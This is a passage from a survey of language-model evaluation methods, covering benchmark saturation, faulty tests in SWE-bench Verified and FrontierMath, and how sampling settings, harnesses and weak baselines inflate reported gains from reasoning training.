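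Expert-written benchmarks showed less saturation than others of comparable age, but Akhtar and colleagues treat this as suggestive because crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average. One of their two examples is also doubtful. They list BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task, as unsaturated despite long exposure. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) say in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the latest models score above 90 percent on it and that developers have stopped including it in their reports. Both could be true if the leading models still differed by several points. The leaderboard used for the survey may also have lacked the newest models, a weakness that Akhtar and colleagues admit affects many of their sources.

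### Thresholds instead of gaps

Deveci and Ataman instead count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80 percent. By that rule, 25 of their 52 benchmarks remained unsaturated, of which 60 percent dated from 2025 and 32 percent from 2024. The effect of age looks much stronger here than in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, which measured the gap between the first and fifth models. That gap can be small on a test of any age, whereas older benchmarks have had more time for some model to pass 80 percent.

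In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) instead call a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80 percent. They tested 41 small open models, of at most 9 billion parameters, on identifying what a user wants from a short request such as "set an alarm". On SNIPS, a test with only seven possible answers, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80 percent. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4 percent on SNIPS but averaged about 21 percent across all the tests.

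No model passed 80 percent on MASSIVE, a test with 60 possible answers, so by the threshold it is not saturated. Yet when Ganesh and colleagues compared its five best models in pairs on 500 requests, none of the ten differences was statistically significant. A researcher relying on the threshold would choose MASSIVE to rank those five models, but 500 requests are not enough to rank them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, also rejects a raw score threshold as a universal criterion. The threshold is still useful as a first warning, particularly where nobody has published enough scores to measure a gap.

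The hardest test does not always separate models best. In the same study, Powerplay11 was the most difficult dataset, with a top score of 53.7 percent, but two easier datasets showed wider differences between the strongest and weakest models.

A harder test can tell models apart again if its difficulty suits them. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of logical reasoning, reports that three frontier models differ by at most three points on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks. On its own main set, seven models score from 44.6 to 77.6 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 lead the third-placed model by at least 16 points, but the 3.4-point gap between those two is small for a set of 195 items.

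### Where the main benchmarks stand

The table below shows the state of each benchmark in early October 2026. Most of the August figures come from *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), which collected published scores for four leading models and several smaller ones. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, using different harnesses. The last column covers research models of up to about 10 billion parameters. "Probably" in that column marks an inference from how badly much larger models did when the benchmark was new.

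| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Room for the best models | Small research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.9% (full MATH set, 2021) | 99.2% (2025) | None | Good range for many |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (2023) | 94.1% (August 2026) | Little | Usable, but guessing gives about 25% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 54.2% (February 2025) | 54.2% (February 2025) | Uncertain, as the score is old | Near the floor |
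| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025, without tools) | 64.7% (August 2026, with tools) | Yes | Probably near the floor |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) | None | Probably at the floor |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 92.5% (August 2026) | Little | Probably near the floor |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) | Yes, on the standard harness | Probably at the floor |
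| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 | Uncertain, because of faulty tests | Usable with care |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% (September 2025) | 79.2% (August 2026) | Some | Probably near the floor |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | — | 88.8% (August 2026) | Little | Probably near the floor |
| OSWorld 2.0 | — | 70.6% (August 2026) | Yes | Probably near the floor |

The last four rows list tests of agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. In the two SWE-bench tests, the model fixes bugs in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench it completes tasks on the command line, and in OSWorld it operates a desktop computer. Agarwal and Jain note that different releases of Terminal-Bench are not comparable, so a score on version 2.1 is a poor measure of progress since an earlier version.

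Several benchmarks went from a few percent to over 90 percent in less than two years, so a benchmark that was hard last year may no longer have room to show a gain. Humanity's Last Exam has saturated more slowly. The best score on it works out to about 38 percent in the survey data of Akhtar and colleagues, and by August 2026 it was 64.7 percent. Part of that increase comes from tools, which the model could use for the newer score.

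Humanity's Last Exam also still ranks the leading models differently from other tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its launch tables show the model scoring 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 but placing last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Unlike the first two versions, which used grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 has a model play unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

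In long games, the record of earlier moves grows with every turn. The harness, or features of the model's service that it uses, determines whether the model sees each earlier observation in full, in summary or not at all. A model that loses track of a rule it discovered fifty moves ago has to discover it again. Better context management can therefore raise the score without changing the model's weights.

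Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, from 62.7 percent on the standard harness to 99.9 percent. ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models. Claude Opus 5, the best model in Agarwal and Jain's August data, scored 30.2 percent, about 32 points lower. Comparing that score with Astra's 99.9 percent would overstate the model's improvement, because more than half of the gap came from the harness.

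The 99.9 percent score is still a valid measure of what the model and software can do together, which a customer might want to know. In a test of methods, context management counts as a method, and its baseline is the same model on the standard harness. The two results also show that whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the software used with the model. Astra has plenty of room to improve on the standard harness but almost none with OpenAI's features.

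### What audits of two benchmarks found

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model tries to solve each problem by changing the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI audited 138 of these problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, some tests may accept only one way of writing the solution or check for behaviour that the problem description never mentions.

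That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84 percent. Scores near 84 percent would then look like a limit on what models can do, when the faulty tests were the cause. The 59.4 percent can't be extended to all 500 problems, because OpenAI deliberately examined the ones that models found hardest, where faulty tests should be most common.

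The audit also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the form that an over-strict test expects, so exposure could help most on the faulty problems. Akhtar and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that scores can plateau because of how a benchmark measures performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

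FrontierMath also contained errors, although expert mathematicians wrote and checked it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7 percent of problems contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The corrected benchmark has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest level.

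These corrections make Tier 4 scores hard to compare over time. On the original problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent in one run and 17 percent across two runs combined, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 percent comes from the corrected set. According to a Digital Applied blog post (2026), GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35 percent on the old set and about 72.5 percent on the new one. If that is right, the corrections alone roughly doubled the model's score.

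Digital Applied also says that the ranking of models stayed similar. So the faulty version could still show which of two models was better at mathematics, even though it badly understated both models' ability. The practical danger for someone testing a method is comparing a baseline from the old set with a new result from the corrected one.

Tier 4 scores also need close examination because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use before the correction, along with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have scored higher on those problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro instead scored 25 percent on the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent on the others. Epoch AI does not consider this difference significant. The groups are too small to rule out some benefit, but the result gives no sign of one.

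*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has now declared Tier 4 saturated. A much harder successor, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and have a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, solved two problems, or 3 percent. That is impressive mathematics, but scores are so close to zero that the benchmark can reveal only very large gains.

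### Benchmarks for small research models

Most academic work on training methods uses models far weaker than the leading ones. MATH-500, and sometimes AIME, can still show gains in these models. The newest benchmarks are often worse choices for them because of floor effects.

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard to replace BIG-Bench Hard, which was too easy and had several other weaknesses. Eight of the older benchmark's 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing earned a high score. Some problems had shortcuts. In one task about shapes described by drawing commands, any description with three line commands was a triangle, so a model could identify it by counting the commands. The problems were also short, about 700 characters on average, and needed few steps.

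The new benchmark replaces each task with a harder one of a similar kind and has 4,520 questions in total. Kazemi and colleagues revised each task until two Gemini models both scored below 70 percent on it. Making a task longer did not always make it harder. When they lengthened true-or-false logic expressions, a model treated each one as a line of Python code and still got the answers right, so they mixed in statements in ordinary language. Because they tuned the difficulty against Gemini models, the benchmark may be slightly unfair to that family.

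At launch, the best reasoning model averaged 54.2 percent across the tasks and the best general-purpose model 23.9 percent. The paper's preferred summary is the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if a model does very badly on even a few tasks. By that measure the two scores were 44.8 and 9.8 percent. A method that improves a model's worst tasks will therefore show a larger gain on the harmonic mean than on the plain average, and the reverse is true for a method that improves its best tasks.

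Small models score so low on this benchmark that their results need careful interpretation. *ReSyn* (2026), which trains models on automatically generated reasoning tasks, found that an ordinary instruction-tuned model of about 7 billion parameters scored lower than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each task. ReSyn training raised the score to 14.29 percent, a relative improvement of about 27 percent but only about three percentage points. The benchmark's size partly makes up for its difficulty. If the test used all 4,520 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

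ReSyn's reported gain does not show that its model reasons better. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on the same benchmark. The model solved 7.9 percent of problems in a single attempt, and the scoring program could not find an answer in 42.9 percent of its outputs. If a method taught this model only to state its answers in the expected form, and the recovered answers were right as often as the others, its score would rise to about 14 percent, an increase twice as large as ReSyn's. On a test this hard, researchers should report the share of outputs with no readable answer, both with and without the method.

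The older BIG-Bench Hard still has some use for telling models apart. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports results for two small models under several training methods. Qwen2.5-3B started at 78 percent on simple logic expressions, and most of the methods raised this to between 82 and 83 percent. It scored about 4 percent on bracket matching whatever the method, and almost every method left it at exactly 58.4 percent on ambiguous pronouns. Qwen3-4B started at 94.8 percent on questions about coloured objects, so it had little room to improve. Scores on individual tasks are worth publishing because an overall average mixes tasks where training can raise the score with tasks where it can't.

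### When developers stop reporting a benchmark

None of the four leading models in Agarwal and Jain's data has a published score on MMLU or MATH-500. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it, so both benchmarks may be saturated. Earlier models' scores support this for MATH-500.

But developers also leave out benchmarks on which models can still improve. Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark on which the best reported result was 73 percent. Agarwal and Jain note that a developer may omit a test because of its cost or because the result would not help to market the model. A missing score is therefore weak evidence of saturation, and a researcher who wants to check for saturation needs scores from several strong models tested under the same conditions.

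When some developers don't report their results on a benchmark, the remaining scores are also misleading. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, has a reported score of 98.6 percent on MATH-500, which would place it among the five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 11.2 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for Claude Opus 5. The MATH-500 results alone would not show this gap.

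## Reasoning-training methods tested again under one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested about forty trained models, including LIMR, whose gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. The models' developers had measured their gains in different ways. Oat-Zero's developers ran AIME once, always chose the model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), and cut answers off at 3,000 tokens. LIMR's developers averaged four runs, allowed some randomness in choosing tokens, and set a limit of 3,072 tokens. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its R1-Distill models and allowed 32,768 tokens.

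Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with one harness, LightEval, on one type of GPU. They tuned the sampling randomness for each model and kept it fixed across benchmarks. They averaged results over ten seeds for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier contest with 40 problems. They used three seeds for MATH-500 and two other sets of mathematics and science problems, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Most models could write up to 32,768 tokens, but LIMR, Oat-Zero and their starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were limited to 4,096.

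The study first appeared in April 2025. A revision in October 2025 added newer methods, models with 32 billion parameters and tests of statistical significance. It also raised the recommended minimum number of AIME runs from ten to thirty. However, the AIME scores for LIMR, Oat-Zero, DeepScaleR and OpenThinker are the same in both versions, so they still come from ten runs.

### How far one model's score moves

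R1-Distill-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by SFT on worked solutions from its much larger model R1. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation of its score between single runs is 6.3 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 1.9 points, and averaging thirty reduces it to 1.0. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation between single runs is only 1.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but no standard deviation in their results tables is above 9, so the 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

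More runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of problems. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7 percent on AIME 2024, which gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one run. If differences in the model's answers between runs contribute a standard error of 6.3 points, the choice of problems contributes about 5.3, because the variances add.

Scores also depend on how randomly the model chooses its words, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always takes the most likely word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed some scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, a related setting that excludes the least likely words, shifted scores by up to 8 points. Lower temperatures made scores more repeatable but also tended to reduce them, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend comparing each model at its own best temperature.

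Short output limits also lower scores, because a model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer gets no credit. This can distort a comparison when training changes how much a model writes. A method that only taught a model to be brief would seem to improve reasoning under a tight limit, but it would not raise scores if the limit were generous.

In the first version of the study, Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenRS model and by up to 6 for R1-Distill-7B. Different GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, which may change one word of an answer and then everything after it. Changing clusters may therefore have much the same effect as changing the random seed. The highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by four or five points by chance alone, so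 these results are weak evidence that some hardware gives higher scores.

The harness made less difference. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 percent on AIME 2024 with both LightEval and another harness, Evalchemy. The SFT model s1.1-7B scored 22.2 percent with one and 17.7 percent with the other, but each figure averages only three runs, so the 4.5-point gap could be noise.

As expected, instruction-tuned models did worse when prompted without the conversation format used in their training. More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did better on MATH-500 when the prompt contained meaningless Latin filler text than when it contained instructions for solving mathematics problems. A baseline measured with a single prompt can therefore be well below what the model can do.

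### How a low baseline creates a gain

When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran four small models on AIME 2024, all four scored lower than their developers had reported. II-Thought fell from 34.2 to 32.0 percent, DeepScaleR from 43.1 to 37.0, FastCuRL from 43.1 to 36.3 and OpenRS3 from 46.7 to 29.7. The starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 28.7, only one point below OpenRS3. OpenRS3's 17-point fall is more than three times the standard deviation of its score between runs, which suggests that its original score reflected more favourable test settings as well as chance.

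Reporting only the best of several scores can cause part of such a fall. Suppose a developer saves ten equally good versions of a model during training, tests each once on AIME 2024 and publishes the best score. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, the published score will be about 10 points too high on average. If the developer instead averages sixteen runs for each version, the best average will be about 2.4 points too high. Running the chosen version again with new seeds removes this error.

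Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven papers for the opposite mistake, a baseline that is too low. They suggest that the starting model may have had the wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature or too few tokens, or that the scoring program may have missed answers written in an unexpected form. Training on the same test format would fix some of these problems and raise the score without improving reasoning. They argue that better prompts and settings could have produced the same increase without any training.

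*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded correct answers and 21.4 points when the rewards were random. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 64.3 percent. A gain of 28.8 points would take it to 93.1 percent, but in their results no model trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored above 87.9. *Spurious Rewards* therefore almost certainly started from a lower score.

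If the model trained on correct rewards finished at 79.4 percent, as Oat-Zero did, the paper's baseline would have been 50.6 percent. With a baseline of 64.3 percent instead, the gain from correct rewards would fall from 28.8 points to about 15, and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to about 8. The 7.4-point difference between the two trained models doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is a safer estimate of how much the correctness of the rewards contributed.

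Some of the baselines that Chandak and colleagues prefer come from Alibaba's own tests, which put worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models were sometimes tested without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, but they think a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few examples. Their other source of corrected baselines is the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Prabhu co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent checks.

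### Which gains reappeared on AIME 2025

The table gives gains from the October 2025 revision for selected methods. A dagger marks a gain significant at p < 0.01.

| Method | Training | Starting model | Baseline, AIME 2025 | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.7% | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.7% | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LUFFY-Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.7% | +6.0 | +14.6† |
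| SimpleRL-Zoo | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | +6.0 | +0.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | +11.7 | +12.0 |
| OpenRS3 | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 22.3% | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| FastCuRL | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 22.3% | +7.6† | +4.2 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 22.3% | +8.3 | +8.0† |
| Nemotron-RR | RL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 22.3% | +19.6† | +10.7† |
| Skywork-OR1 | RL | R1-Distill-7B | 39.0% | +8.4† | +10.7† |
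| DAPO | RL | Qwen2.5-32B | 2.3% | +35.0† | +30.0† |
| s1.1 | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | +6.7 | +13.7† |
| OpenThinker | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | +18.2† | +18.7† |
| Sky-T1-Preview | SFT | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.0% | +21.3† | +9.7 |
| OpenThinker-32B | SFT | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.0% | +52.8† | +37.3† |

The gains of LIMR, Oat-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo did not transfer to AIME 2025. The gains of DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1, Open Reasoner Zero, DAPO and the smaller OpenThinker transferred fully or almost fully, while Nemotron-RR and FastCuRL kept a little over half of theirs. OpenRS3 had no clear gain to transfer.

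Across all the revised results, twelve models trained by reinforcement learning gained at least 5 points on AIME 2024, and eight of them kept at least half of that gain on AIME 2025. Fifteen SFT models gained at least 5 points on AIME 2024, and fourteen of them kept at least half. These counts favour SFT, but an exact test gives p = 0.14. The test also assumes that the models are independent, although several share a starting model or a developer.

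The division into two groups is also inconsistent. Hochlehnert and colleagues list Eurus2 Prime among the SFT models and compare it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives it gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Compared with that model, it scored 2.0 points lower on AIME 2024 and 5.6 points higher on AIME 2025.

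### Does reinforcement learning overfit?

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement-learning methods are very prone to overfitting and that SFT generalises better. They point out that models trained by reinforcement learning score sharply lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But AIME 2025 was harder for the starting models too. DeepScaleR's score fell by 6.7 points between the two tests, and its starting model's fell by 6.4.

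LIMR and Oat-Zero are better evidence for overfitting because their gains disappeared, rather than only their scores falling. The first version of the study describes this group's AIME 2024 improvements as significant, but the revised results mark neither model's gain as significant. LIMR's gain of 10 points is more than six standard errors across its ten runs, so the test must have compared results problem by problem, which also accounts for the uncertainty from having only thirty problems. LIMR did improve on those thirty, but it might have improved much less on thirty others.

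LIMR and Oat-Zero probably did not overfit to AIME 2024 alone. LIMR gained 12.2 points on MATH-500, 17.6 on Minerva and 10.3 on OlympiadBench, and Oat-Zero gained about 15 points or more on each. All six gains are significant at p < 0.001. These benchmarks are larger than AIME, so choosing a version of the model that scored well by chance is a poor explanation for the gains. But all three benchmarks are older than the Qwen2.5 models, so the gains could still come partly from problems the models memorized in training.

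A floor effect explains roughly half of the gain that LIMR and Oat-Zero lost on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, LIMR raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.53. The same increase from the AIME 2025 baseline of 8.7 percent would give 13.9 percent, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 10 on AIME 2024. For Oat-Zero, the expected gain falls from 7.3 points to about 4.

It does not explain the rest, since LUFFY-Zero gained 14.6 points from the same baseline. But chance can hide an expected gain of 4 or 5 points on a test of thirty problems.

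Differences in training also make the comparison with SFT unfair. OpenThinker was trained on long worked solutions by R1, a much stronger model, while LIMR and Oat-Zero were trained mostly on their own attempts. Their answers were also limited to 4,096 tokens, an eighth of OpenThinker's limit, and a harder contest may need longer solutions. None of the comparisons in the table gives reinforcement learning and SFT the same starting model, problems and output limit, as a fair test would.

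The starting model seems to matter a lot. DeepScaleR, Nemotron-RR and Skywork-OR1 all began with R1-Distill models, which had already learned from R1's solutions. LUFFY-Zero also learned partly from solutions written by another model. Reinforcement learning may produce gains that transfer more easily if the model can already write long solutions. But Open Reasoner Zero and DAPO started from ordinary base models and their gains also transferred, so starting with that ability can't be a requirement.

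Another of the study's examples of overfitting appears to come from a measurement error. In the study's first version, OpenThinker2, an SFT model, scored 81.6 percent on MATH-500, below the 88.3 percent of its predecessor, OpenThinker. It also did worse on Minerva and OlympiadBench. Its developers had not reported results on those benchmarks, and Hochlehnert and colleagues inferred that the developers had chosen training data to suit the tests they did report. In the revised version, OpenThinker2 scores 94.4 percent on MATH-500 and beats OpenThinker on all three benchmarks, but the text still repeats the original conclusion.

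The results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Several reinforcement-learning recipes for Qwen2.5 base models produced gains on older benchmarks that mostly vanished on AIME 2025. Other recipes, some of them applied to the same base models, did not show this drop-off.

### The case for gains on hard, unseen problems

Skywork-OR1 is probably the best single piece of evidence that reinforcement learning can help with new, hard problems. Its starting model scored 39.0 percent on AIME 2025, well above the floor, and 94.1 percent on MATH-500, so it could already solve most easier contest problems. Reinforcement learning added a significant 10.7 points on AIME 2025 and a significant 8.4 on AIME 2024, as well as 6.3 points on OlympiadBench.

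DAPO shows much larger gains, but part of them probably comes from a weak baseline. The baseline, Qwen2.5-32B, is a base model without instruction training, and it scored only 2.3 percent on AIME 2025. Base models often fail to give their answers in the format a test requires. The instruction-tuned version scored 13.0 percent. DAPO scored 32.3 percent, which is 19.3 points higher, and it beat the instruction-tuned version by 27.3 points on AIME 2024. Learning the test's format is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

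However, Skywork-OR1, Nemotron-RR and DAPO appeared after the 2025 contest, so their training data might include some of its problems. DeepScaleR is less likely to have this problem because its developers released it in February 2025, the month of the contest. Its gain of 8.0 points is smaller, but it is the most statistically reliable AIME 2025 result among the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B.

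Reinforcement learning did not help every strong model. QwQ-32B scored 69.0 percent on AIME 2025, while INTELLECT-2, which began with QwQ-32B and added further reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 percent, a drop within the noise. QwQ-32B itself came from reinforcement learning, so this may only mean that a second round of the same kind of training adds little.

Another objection is that the gains are real but the model has not learned to solve anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure is called Pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models when k was small, but the base models did better when k was large. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes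 a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. SFT on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could introduce new ways of reasoning.

In the first version of their paper, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested up to ten attempts and found no consistent loss from reinforcement learning. In the revision, they allowed up to 128 attempts and found that DeepScaleR and FastCuRL both did worse than R1-Distill-1.5B when given many attempts, though they call the effect minor. This is compatible with DeepScaleR's 8-point gain on AIME 2025, because that score measures how often a single attempt succeeds.

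Pass@k with a large k is a questionable test of reasoning on AIME, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 128 times would hit the right number for about 12 percent of problems. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely will hit the right answer by chance more often than a trained model that repeats the same mistake. Checking the reasoning in the successful attempts would help settle how much this matters.

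Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gains can be useful. A user usually wants one answer, and a model that finds the solution half the time is much better than one that finds it once in fifty attempts. But if RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should do little on problems that the starting model never solves, and a method's gain should shrink as a benchmark includes more of them. DAPO's result shows that a low baseline alone doesn't prevent a large gain, since a model that solves 2.3 percent of problems on average may still solve many of them occasionally.

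### Separating difficulty from freshness

A program can generate new problems at every level of difficulty, so its tests avoid mixing the effects of freshness and difficulty, as a comparison of AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 does. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built 44 program-generated tasks for *BeyondBench*.

For each task, a generator draws settings, such as the length of a list or the number of empty cells in a Sudoku, and then produces a problem. There are so many possible problems that a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it gets. A solver either confirms that the problem has exactly one solution or lists every solution, and any solution on the list counts as correct. This avoids the wrong answer keys found in many older benchmarks.

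The tasks fall into three suites. The Easy Suite has 29 tasks, such as arithmetic, counting and simple statistics. The Medium Suite has five families of number sequences. The Hard Suite has ten kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, graph colouring and logic grids. The work needed to solve these puzzles can grow extremely quickly with their size. On the Hard Suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2 percent, Qwen2.5-72B 33.4 and Llama-3.3-70B 27.2, so none of these models was near the ceiling or the floor.

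Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 existing models and found that accuracy fell sharply as the problems became more complex. Memorised answers can't explain the drop, because the problems were new at every level. To learn whether a method's gain also shrinks, a researcher would have to test the same model on the suites with and without the method.

Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because the suites contain different kinds of task. If training helped less with Sudoku than with number sequences, Sudoku might be harder, or it might need skills the training did not cover. The clearest comparison would use one task at several sizes, such as Sudoku with 30, 40 and 50 empty cells, which the generators can produce.

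BeyondBench also makes a problem smaller if its expected solution would take up more than 85 percent of the model's output limit, and keeps doing so until the solution fits. Models with different limits may therefore face problems of different difficulty, so their scores are not strictly comparable. A trained model and its baseline normally have the same limit, so the adjustment should not affect a method's gain.

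Testing a model on fresh problems prevents it from relying on memorised answers, but it may still use a memorised procedure. For example, a model trained on thousands of generated Sudokus may learn a routine that solves new Sudokus but doesn't help with any other task. Srivastava and colleagues count this as genuine learning, which is reasonable for a test of whether the model can do the task. Showing that training improved reasoning in general would require gains on tasks that the training did not include.

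## Old test problems compared with newly written ones

Newly generated puzzles rule out memorised answers, but they don't measure how much memorised answers raise scores on an older benchmark. To measure that, researchers write new problems as hard as the old ones and test the same models on both sets. A lower score on the new set suggests familiarity with the old one. The model may have memorised the answers or solution methods for the old problems, or its developers may have kept whichever version of the model scored best on them.

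This design comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, and compared how existing classifiers did on the old and new pictures. They wanted to check whether classifiers had overfit to test sets that the field had used for years. Language models can be exposed to a test more directly, because their training data come largely from the web, where benchmark problems circulate with their solutions.

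### New grade-school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared GSM8K with newly written problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems, without help from language models.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues asked for GSM1k problems with the same mix of solution lengths as GSM8K, then discarded some until the sizes of the answers also matched, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets.

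In the latest version of the paper, accuracy drops by up to 8 percent on the new problems. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy (Spearman r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop. But even the most affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 percent and still solved over half of the new problems.

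The best models showed almost no drop on the newly written problems. Their developers may have been more careful about training data, or the models may be strong enough to solve such problems even without having seen them before. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

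If they are right, GSM1k provides little evidence about whether the best models have memorised GSM8K. Memory can raise a score only on problems that the model would otherwise get wrong, and a model that solves 95 percent of new problems has few such problems. Detecting familiarity in strong models requires problems that are hard for them and have circulated widely.

### Automatic variants of contest problems

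AIME problems meet both conditions. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each problem into a template with blanks, a program that picks valid values for the blanks, and another program that computes the answer. For example, a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 away becomes one in which somebody has n apples and gives away k, and the answer program returns n − k. Running the programs again takes almost no computation and produces a new problem of the same kind with a known answer.

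Before accepting a template, the system checked that the programs ran and gave the known answer for the original numbers. GPT-5 had up to 20 tries per problem, and all 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 passed. Six auditors with doctorates then solved the AIME variants without seeing the code and accepted every one.

Sixteen models from nine families, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each problem five times. The table gives their average scores.

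| Benchmark | Original problems | Score on originals | Score on variants | Change in points | Models that dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
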